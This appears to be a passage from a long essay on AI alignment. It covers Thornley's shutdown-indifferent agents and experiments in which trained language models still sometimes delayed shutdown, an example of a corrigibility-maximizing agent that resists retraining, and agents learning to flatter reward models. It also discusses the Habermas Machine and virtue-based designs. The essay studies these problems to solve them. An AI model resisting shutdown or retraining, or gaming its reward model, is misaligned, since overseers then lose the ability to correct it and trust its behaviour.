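| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. In both rows, resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip, so it allows shutdown.

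The proof requires that resisting shutdown use up some of the agent's resources. Thornley thinks it almost always will, since resistance takes time, energy or computing power that could go into making paperclips. One exception is an agent that builds its factory on the best site and happens to block the only shutdown button by doing so. Having several separate ways to shut the agent down would deal with this.

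To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), used a small grid with coins in it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to many grids and to language models. In one of their grids the agent has two moves, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button it gets a third move, which brings a coin worth 4 within reach. The researchers scale the rewards so that the best result for each length of game counts as 1. The agent then plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds, and in round i the researchers multiply its reward by

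0.9^(a − (i − 1)/2)

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same length. An agent that has played the long game ten times in a row gets 59% of the usual reward for playing it again and 169% for playing the short one. Since it can't remember what it did, it can't take turns. The best it can do is press the button half the time and collect the best coin either way.

Cullen and colleagues tested their agents on grids that were not used in training. The agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is an even split between lengths and ordinary agents scored 0. They collected 74% of what was available for the length they chose, compared with 67% or 64% for ordinary agents, depending on the algorithm. The researchers hadn't expected this advantage and suspect that acting randomly kept the agents from memorizing the training grids.

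The first test on a language model was less encouraging. When a small Llama model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown, it did so 91% of the time after ordinary training and 47% of the time after the new training. The theory predicts that it should never do so, and 47% looks close to random choice.

A later post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes training two larger models. The models were asked questions in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score for every length. After training, the average probability of choosing delay fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 42% to 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Randomness alone would have moved both figures toward 50%, so the training taught the models something closer to the theory. But the Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delay was better for every length, which the theory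 doesn't require. All the questions were multiple-choice, and a 30% chance of interfering with shutdown would be far too high in a system with real power.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can get full marks for usefulness on the grid while settling for the coin worth 2 half the time, because the measure only covers how well it did for the length it chose. If the larger coin were worth 400, the agent would still press the button only half the time. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in either case he would rather have kept his money. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison by arguing that this reasoning fails for someone who prefers to avoid jail, whereas Thornley's agent has no preference about how long it lasts. That answer shows that the agent is consistent, but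 it doesn't help a user who wanted the coin worth 400.

Thorstad also doubts that the remedy is necessary. His dog prefers to eat what it finds on a walk, but once he tells it to drop the food, it prefers to drop it. An agent that cares what people want might likewise prefer to shut down when asked. This is a fair point about agents that have learned to care, but Thornley means his proposal as a further defence for when training has failed and the agent cares only about something like paperclips.

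Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would extend the idea from shutdown to any change of task. An assistant that maximizes its total reward across all its conversations has a reason to talk users into giving it easier work. An assistant with no preference between tasks could do each one well without trying to influence which one it got. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

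### Whether everything maximizes something

A formal objection to all these designs is that every agent maximizes some utility function. Whatever an agent does, a theorist can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence of actions and 0 to every other. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges has maximized the utility of doing exactly that. The same method works for things that aren't agents, such as a stone, because a theorist can write a utility function that gives 1 to lying still.

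The mathematics is correct, but the description fits only because the theorist writes the utility function after seeing what happens. Any behavior can be described this way, so the description predicts nothing. Gustafsson's own argument requires him to forbid this move. Otherwise the professor could say he wanted contract A after three swaps, and the dean would not have exploited him. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only where it can be rational to care about the difference. With a restriction like that, the claim that an agent maximizes utility can turn out to be false.

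Without one, the label "maximizer" fits everything and doesn't describe how an agent reaches its decisions. Three advisers might all recommend the clarinet to the student. One scored the clarinet at 71 points and law at 70, another couldn't rank the careers and tossed a coin, and the third noticed that the student talks about law only when she mentions her father. A single utility function can describe all three recommendations, but the objection to alignment is about the differences in how the advisers reached them.

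Thornley's definition of preference has the same limitation, because an agent that picks at random may have found two values impossible to compare or may never have considered them. This doesn't matter for shutdown, since he cares only about what the agent does. But training an agent to choose at random is not evidence that it recognizes incommensurable values.

### Modest means to given ends

Horkheimer complained that modern reason has made itself unable to judge ends, and an agent can pursue an end moderately without ever examining it. Thornley's paperclip agent is a clear example. It lets people turn it off, which is a great improvement, but for any given length of time it runs, it still maximizes paperclips. Thornley considers it an advantage that his method works for almost any goal the agent has.

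A quantilizer takes even more for granted, because somebody has to supply both the score and the ordinary behaviour it draws on. *Embedded Agency* treats the source of this trusted behaviour as an open question. If a housing association has put union members' repairs last for twenty years, a quantilizer based on its records will probably keep doing so. It will rarely do anything much worse or much better than the association's staff did. Custom becomes the standard for what is acceptable, although nobody has asked whether the custom is right.

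The complaint about exchangeable values doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, which can value both honesty and kindness without a fixed rate of exchange between them. But expected utility theory takes ends as given, and dropping its completeness axiom doesn't provide a way to judge which ends are worth having. A rent agent that can't rank a family's heating against the tidiness of its accounts also has incomplete preferences. Its failure to rank them is a mistake, but it can't be identified from the axioms alone.

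How an agent handles gaps in its preferences matters a great deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a system able to represent such gaps could bring hard choices to people's attention. A careers program built this way would list the reasons for law and for the clarinet, and indicate that its information doesn't settle the choice. The student would then have to think about what sort of life she wants. If the program picked law at random instead, she might never consider that question.

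## Designs that reason about ends

A careers program that sets out the reasons for choosing law and for choosing the clarinet leaves the student to judge between them. Some researchers want AI systems to take a larger part in such judgements by working out what people would conclude if they thought harder, or what they could agree on together. Others want to build agents that don't separate means from ends. Both approaches try to restore the reasoning about ends that Horkheimer described as lost, so they address the objection more directly than designs that make a machine uncertain, obedient or moderate.

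### What people would want on reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the most ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He thought a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would predict these wishes and act only where the predictions for different people converged.

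In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help him would hand him box B. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes about how to live. He didn't want the first programmers to make their own values permanent for everyone, and he wanted to leave room for moral growth.

This improves on satisfying people's existing preferences, since a persecutor's wishes might not survive better information and more thought. But while the man can open box B and see the diamond, nobody can check a prediction about what humanity would want after reflection it has never done. If the machine concludes that the widow would, on reflection, give up her Sunday bus, she can't argue with the wiser version of herself that it imagined. The designers also have to define better thinking before the machine can predict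 where it leads. They might give the imagined widow more philosophy to read or more time with her neighbours, and get different answers. Choosing between these is already a judgement about ends, which the designers make without the widow.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind tested a much smaller design, in which living people write the opinions and judge the results. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described a system that drafts statements for groups who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine because Habermas had argued that agreement can emerge when rational people discuss a question under ideal conditions. The system is a hard case for the objection that alignment extends instrumental reason, because it uses preference learning to help people reason together.

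Each member of a small group privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model, a personalized reward model, predicted from each member's paragraph how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to draft revised statements, which the members also ranked.

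An earlier version added up scores for how much each person would like a draft. Rankings avoid the assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and they give people less reason to exaggerate. But like the comparisons used to train chatbots, they don't record how much a choice matters to someone.

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to write statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, and their statements were shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after a correction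 for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The criticisms led to statements that participants liked more. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two thirds of the time, but they might just have liked what they had worked on. So Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that hadn't seen the criticisms. Participants ranked those statements lower.

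The groups also ended up less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the minority side of a question from the percentage on the majority side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, which is equivalent to one person in a group split three to two joining the majority in one discussion out of five. Groups whose members read one another's opinions without mediation did not converge.

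Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met online for three one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed the same nine questions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

### Whether optimized agreement rests on reasons

Habermas, who died in 2026, rejected the project. DeepMind had not asked his permission to use his name, and he was "horrified" when he heard about it, according to a New Yorker article by Alex Ross quoted in *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2026). The blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025) relays a German newspaper report in which he said that the researchers had misunderstood his theory.

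The charge of misunderstanding has a good argument behind it, though his disapproval doesn't show that the machine is harmful. The philosopher Alessandro Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's view, Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of discussion and does not want discussion structured to produce it. People who argue in good faith assume that a good enough argument could persuade the other side, but they don't have to aim for a statement that everyone will sign.

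Suppose five residents use the machine to discuss the Sunday bus. The widow defends it, and the transport officer argues for the second school bus. The machine proposes the statement "We believe the town should look for affordable ways to help all residents reach the places that matter to them," and all five endorse it. The officer can then cut the Sunday bus and still believe he has followed the statement, because he did look for affordable ways to help. If the widow criticizes the statement, the machine revises the wording until it predicts more support, and the officer never has to answer her. In communicative reason, her challenge would oblige him to give a reason.

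The evidence doesn't settle whether this is what happened in the experiments. On the one hand, people gave reasons in their paragraphs and judged the final statements themselves, and the reward model only selected the drafts they saw. The statements also didn't simply favour the majority. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and an analysis of the texts gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On the other hand, people converged after reading a statement selected for its appeal, but not after reading each other's reasons directly. The statement may have made those reasons easier to take in, or it may have been worded so that nobody objected. Groups also converged when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the effect probably comes from mediation in general and not from the reward model in particular. But a human mediator can also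 smooth over a disagreement that people ought to have had.

To find out, researchers would have to ask participants which argument changed their minds, then test whether their agreement survives a new counterargument. Endorsement ratings can't show this, and they may also reflect trust in the machine itself. In a 2025 letter to Science, summarized in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may have misunderstood how the system's designers built it and so thought it more objective than it was.

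In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects to how the work is divided between people and the machine. People write opinions and rate statements, always alone, and the machine does everything in between. The machine also helped set the agenda, since a language model wrote the candidate questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants could answer whether to lower the voting age but could not say that the group ought to be discussing something else. Palomo Hernández and Alvaro Oleart argue in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025) that treating democracy's difficulties as technical problems does further harm by taking the politics out of them.

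DeepMind's researchers accept some of these limits. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticize and should not become binding policy by themselves. They also suggest showing people how the reward model has interpreted them, so that people can correct it. Common ground can also mean a clear account of what a group disagrees about. For the bus, that might be "We agree that people without cars need to get around, and we disagree about whether this matters more than a second school bus." This statement would be more useful to the widow than the one everybody endorsed, because the officer would still owe her an answer.

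Larger groups will make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine seeking endorsement from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements, and that it would be hard to tell whether it had invented some of the opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages, with the statements open to inspection at every stage. But if 60 people depend on the Sunday bus and sit at 60 different tables, each may be outnumbered nine to one, and the tables' statements may omit the bus before anyone counts how many people mentioned it.

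*Habermolt* (2026) argues that deliberation is also hard to scale because participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people would spend less of it reading and answering each other, which is when they might change their minds. If the widow's representative persuades the officer's, the officer himself may never learn why the cemetery matters.

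A machine can help people deliberate while they still talk to one another directly. Tessler and colleagues mention a Stanford platform on which participants talk by video and software only manages the discussion. Participants rated these conversations as highly as ones with human moderators, and agreed that the group had considered opposing arguments. A Habermas Machine that wrote the minutes of such a meeting would do much less damage than one that replaced the meeting.

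### Who should choose the ends

Who decides what a machine is for is a separate question from whether a council uses it to reach a decision. Tessler and colleagues begin their follow-up paper with a case where the public helped decide. In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was fair to older people and whether it neglected urgent cases. Patients, doctors and advocates debated it in public consultations, which led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables.

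Like the old algorithm, the new one calculates without reflecting on the value of a life. But people who might die because of its objective could criticize that objective, and their criticism changed it. This is the best example so far of an optimizing system whose ends stayed open to revision. Tessler and colleagues report that the process took 20 years, which is longer than many patients can wait.

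Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine the case for such procedures in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. They point out that training on human comparisons and training on written principles both put norms into a system, and that neither determines who chooses those norms. Experts could write a model's constitution, as Anthropic did, or the people the model affects could write it. Collecting comparisons from thousands of raters doesn't make a system democratic if the company decides what to ask them and what to do with the answers.

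The main argument for democracy here starts from uncertainty. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and philosophers disagree about whether there is a single right answer and how anyone could know it. A company that could prove its norms correct would be justified in imposing them. Nobody has such a proof, which Steingrüber and Baum say leaves a gap in the justification. Democrats hope to fill that gap by giving everyone affected a say.

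The gap matters most where AI restricts what people can do. Steingrüber and Baum imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. This doesn't coerce its owner if she can use another assistant or walk to the butcher, but if the assistant has become the only practical way to shop, whoever wrote its norms has real power over what she eats. One remedy is therefore to make sure people can always choose among several differently aligned systems, and experts could write the norms for all of them.

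This remedy works for shoppers, but a choice of products is no substitute for a say in the norms when the people an AI system affects can't choose it. A tenant doesn't choose the rent agent that her housing association uses, and the kidney patients couldn't switch to a different national waiting list.

Some people also defend democracy on the ground that crowds judge well. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter has a 60% chance of being right and they all judge independently, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and that the same mathematics could support leaving decisions to a panel of experts. Voters will be especially unlikely to judge independently if most of them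 ask the same few chatbots what to think.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two further difficulties. A democratic procedure needs rules, such as equal votes, that someone could reasonably reject before it begins. What everyone can accept may also be too little to guide a machine. The first difficulty applies to every way of making decisions, including leaving them to experts. The second is more serious and is one reason they favour combining expert judgement with public participation. A hospital, for example, could let doctors estimate how long patients would live with a new kidney and let a public body decide how much those years should count.

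In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody can solve alignment once and for all. A system can have a faulty objective, be too opaque for people to check, or serve some people at the expense of others, and fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the rest. So he thinks institutions have to keep managing the problem, and people affected by a system need ways to contest its objectives. This answers the objection well because it treats choosing ends as something people continue to do after the engineers have finished.

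### Standards for a role

A public body can't vote on every answer a chatbot gives, so the system still needs some way to apply what people decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with the standards of its social role. A narrow tool would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the role would negotiate these standards. They want many systems, each following norms that people with different values have agreed on, instead of one powerful system that satisfies humanity's combined preferences.

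In the case of the café owner who wanted a customer review, developers would ask what a good assistant owes to her and to the people who read her website, instead of asking 100 raters which answer they prefer. A rater can enjoy the invented review and still judge that a good assistant wouldn't write it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think current methods confuse these two kinds of judgement. If developers separate them, the owner's wishes no longer decide what the assistant should write, because her readers also have a stake in its role.

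Role standards are more open to criticism than a learned score, because people already argue about what makes a good nurse or a good planner. But roles also reflect the habits of the institutions that created them. By many landlords' standards, a good rent collector frightens people into paying. Negotiation will correct this only if the tenants have some power in it, and people who can't afford to move have very little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that people could agree to for mutual benefit despite their differences, which is stricter than requiring only that the weaker side put up with them. Someone still has to apply that test and be able to reject a deal that fails it.

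*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, develops a related idea, thick models of value. They argue that utility functions and preference rankings can't separate a person's values from other influences on her choices, and that unstructured text can't do so reliably. A thick model would give values enough structure for a system to distinguish a lasting value from a passing wish, recognize goods that people can only have together, and apply a value to a new situation. The paper also argues that institutions need aligning along with AI systems, since a machine that perfectly serves a harmful organization does harm.

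Suppose a man watches videos until three every morning but says he wants to be awake for his daughter at breakfast. A system that learns from his clicks will offer another video. One with a thick model could recognize that breakfast with his daughter matters to him in a way that the next video doesn't. This is closer to how a friend would understand him, but it also gives the system a new kind of authority over him, because it can discount what he asks for as a passing wish. That judgment could be wrong, since he might be watching the videos because he hopes to make a film. He therefore needs to be able to see how the system has classified his wishes and correct it.

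### Promoting kindness kindly

Peli Grietzer's essay in The Gradient, *After Orthogonality* (2026), makes the more radical argument that rational people don't have goals, at least in the sense of a final state of the world that all their actions serve, and that rational AI systems shouldn't have them either. Grietzer argues that people act within practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. The concept of a practice comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In Grietzer's version, it is a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions, in which doing something well tends to make it possible to do more things well later.

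Grietzer's main example is the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Good mathematics may be elegant, rigorous or useful, but Tao thinks the best of it also belongs to a larger story, building on earlier work and leading to more good mathematics of many kinds. A fine proof is good partly because it makes more good mathematics possible, so it would be odd to ask whether it is a means to later mathematics or an end in itself. Grietzer compares an action in a practice to a note in a melody, which is part of the melody rather than a means to it.

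Horkheimer complained that modern reason justifies things only by their usefulness. Grietzer answers that usefulness can be evidence that something is worth doing for its own sake. When physicists defend quantum theory by pointing to the technology it made possible, they are showing that the theory belongs to a flourishing whole, not that it is worth only as much as the technology. Someone who insists on sorting values into means and ends would conclude from the same facts that the theory was only a means.

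Grietzer describes how people act within a practice as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician, for example, advances mathematics by doing mathematics well. A scientist who cared only about spreading the truth might use bribery and propaganda if they worked, but science depends on people trying to spread the truth by scientific means. A scientist may be confident in a theory that is wrong, and if she can win only by producing good evidence, her colleagues have a chance to discover the error. Requiring people to pursue an end by good means therefore protects it from those who have misunderstood it.

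Grietzer treats virtues such as kindness and honesty as practices too, except that they apply to everything a person does. A kind person wants there to be more kindness in future but will pursue it only by kind means. To turn this into a rule for a machine, he adds two numbers for each possible action:

value of an action = B(kindness of the action) + C(expected kindness of the agent's future actions)

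Both functions have upper limits, and the limit on C is tighter. The essay gives no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose an AI agent answers the telephone for a charity that finds visitors for lonely people. An old man rings in tears because his visitor has moved away. The agent rates the kindness of each possible action from 0 to 10, and B is simply that rating. If F is the total kindness it expects from its later actions, let

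C = 3 × F / (F + 300)

C rises with F but never reaches 3. The agent has three options:

| Option | Kindness now (B) | Expected future kindness (F) | Value of the future (C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk with him for an hour | 9 | 200 | 1.2 | 10.2 |
| Talk for 40 minutes, then ask what helped | 8.5 | 600 | 2.0 | 10.5 |
| Record him crying and publish it to raise money | 1 | 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

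An agent that maximized total kindness would publish the recording, because the donations would pay for years of kind telephone calls. Grietzer's agent wouldn't, even if the recording raised a thousand times as much. The future can add at most 3 points, so the agent never chooses an action that is more than 3 points less kind than an alternative. But it gives the future enough weight to shorten the call a little and learn something that will help later callers. In a footnote, Grietzer suggests adding another function for other people's future kindness. The agent might then also ask the old man whether he would like to ring some of the other callers.

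The rule is practical only if kind actions usually lead to more kindness. Grietzer calls this requirement the material efficacy condition. If the only way to keep a helpline open were to humiliate its callers, an agent following the rule would refuse, and the helpline would soon close. He thinks kindness, like mathematics, mostly meets the condition, because there are nearly always actions that are very kind and also encourage kindness later.

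The limits create difficulties of their own. The agent could give up half a point of kindness on every call for the sake of later calls, and no caller would ever get its full attention. Once the agent expects a great deal of future kindness, expecting more hardly changes C. Going from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000 adds less than 0.001 points. That removes most of the agent's motive for seizing power, but it would be almost as indifferent to a fault that halved its future kindness. A designer could choose a different curve, but would then have to decide how much unkindness today a better future is worth, which is the sort of tradeoff the design was supposed to avoid.

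### Corrigibility as a virtue

Grietzer thinks the same structure could make an agent corrigible. Suppose a designer instead tells an agent to maximize how often it accepts correction over its lifetime. It expects to accept 1,000 corrections, then learns that its programmers are about to retrain it in a way that will reduce the total to 100. It can resist this once and accept 999 later corrections, so it resists. An agent that values corrigibility as a goal therefore has a reason to resist the people it is supposed to obey.

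If the agent follows Grietzer's rule with corrigibility in place of kindness, resisting the retraining scores 0 for the present and at most 3 for the future. Accepting it scores 10 for the present, whatever happens later. The agent accepts, but it can also tell the programmers that the change will make it harder to correct. A virtue is therefore a better fit than a bare prohibition for the active cooperation that Soares and colleagues wanted.

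The arithmetic depends on the agent having the right idea of corrigibility. It also covers only one virtue at a time. Kindness and corrigibility conflict when an order is cruel, and Grietzer leaves the question of how the virtues fit together for later work. Anthropic's constitution at least says which of the two should prevail.

*Aligning to Virtues* argues that virtues are more flexible than rules. Someone who obeys a rule against lying may still mislead people, while an honest person tries to make sure others understand. Another advantage, according to the essay, is that a virtuous AI system would find it easier to preserve its values when people tried to train it to do harm. That would stop some criminals. But if the system had a mistaken idea of honour, people who noticed the mistake would find it just as hard to correct.

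### Whether the rule escapes calculation

One objection is that Grietzer's agent still adds up utilities and picks the highest total. Grietzer concedes that expected utility theory can describe such an agent, although the utility function would look unnatural. The agent actually calculates and compares these totals, whereas the theory can be made to fit any behaviour after the fact. Its values are also exchangeable within limits, since the agent in the example traded half a point of present kindness for 0.8 points of future value.

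An ordinary maximizer values the state of the world and treats its own actions as means to it, so a good enough result can justify any action. Grietzer's agent gives most of the weight to the character of the action itself. This protects the old man from a plan that uses him for other people's benefit, which is a large part of what people fear from instrumental reason. But the rule doesn't test whether kindness is worth pursuing or whether the agent has understood it. Those judgements go into the rating before the rule is applied.

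Some critics doubt that a virtue can guide an intelligent agent. A planner can search for ways to reach a goal, and a smarter planner finds better ones, but a virtue seems only to describe how someone behaves. On this view, a programmer who wanted to build a loyal friend would have to think of every situation a friend might face and write code for each one. Such a program would be safe because it would never search for surprising ways to be loyal, but it would be useless in any situation the programmer hadn't foreseen.

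Code isn't the only alternative to a goal, which weakens this objection. Language models learn from examples and can often tell that a new remark is unkind even if nobody has listed it. Grietzer's proposal depends on this ability, since the agent can use all its intelligence to find actions that rate highly for kindness. The agent can and must also predict the effects of those actions, because a person who never checks whether her help does any good isn't very kind. It is an open empirical question whether a model's grasp of kindness stays reliable under a powerful search for highly rated actions, and experience with reward models gives some reason for doubt.

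The essay's appendix on training strengthens this doubt. Grietzer suggests training the agent on a reward model's ratings of how kind each action is, while limiting the total reward the agent can earn. The reward model would probably be a language model. An agent can then learn to sound kind to the reward model, just as a chatbot can learn to flatter its raters. To address this, Grietzer proposes building a better reward model from the trained agent and repeating the process, provided that human experts judge that each new version understands kindness better.

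This might work with good experts, because each round gives people a chance to notice that the model has confused kindness with flattery. But experts are a narrow group of critics. Grietzer's procedure doesn't include asking the old man, who knows something about whether the telephone call was kind that a specialist reading the transcript may not.

### When a practice is bad

Practices can also effectively promote things that nobody should want. MacIntyre allowed in *After Virtue* (1981) that some practices might be evil, and Grietzer admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves too. A gang may have high standards of loyalty and intimidation. Its best members train the next generation, and every successful threat makes the next one easier. Intimidation promotes itself at least as reliably as kindness does, so the material efficacy condition cannot be used to distinguish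 good practices from bad ones.

Commenters on *Aligning to Virtues* raised a similar problem. One asked whom a dutiful machine would owe its duty to, and whether its honour would be the kind that leads to killings. Another thought people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. The author suggests several ways of choosing virtues, including deferring to the traditions that produced them, letting different people try out different ones, and reasoning about their consequences. The last brings back the question of which consequences are good.

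Practitioners can criticize their own standards, and often do it better than anyone else. Tao says that mathematicians should keep debating what good mathematics is, and he includes outside observers in that debate. Outsiders can usually leave it to the mathematicians, because a dull theorem doesn't harm them, but rent collection can lead to tenants being evicted. If a rent agent learned its trade from collectors who admired a well-judged threat, it could become excellent by their standards and improve those standards with every letter it sent. The tenants would be best placed to say what was wrong with the standards, even though they don't belong to the practice.

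Grietzer answers that kindness, honesty and respect should govern every other practice, so a good rent agent would have to collect rent kindly. That would rule out the threats if the agent's idea of kindness came from outside the trade. The idea would stay open to correction only if the tenants helped judge it. They could rate the letters they receive and explain their ratings, and they would need the power to make the association change a standard it wanted to keep. They would fit naturally into the step of Grietzer's design where people decide whether a new reward model reflects a better understanding of kindness than the old one.
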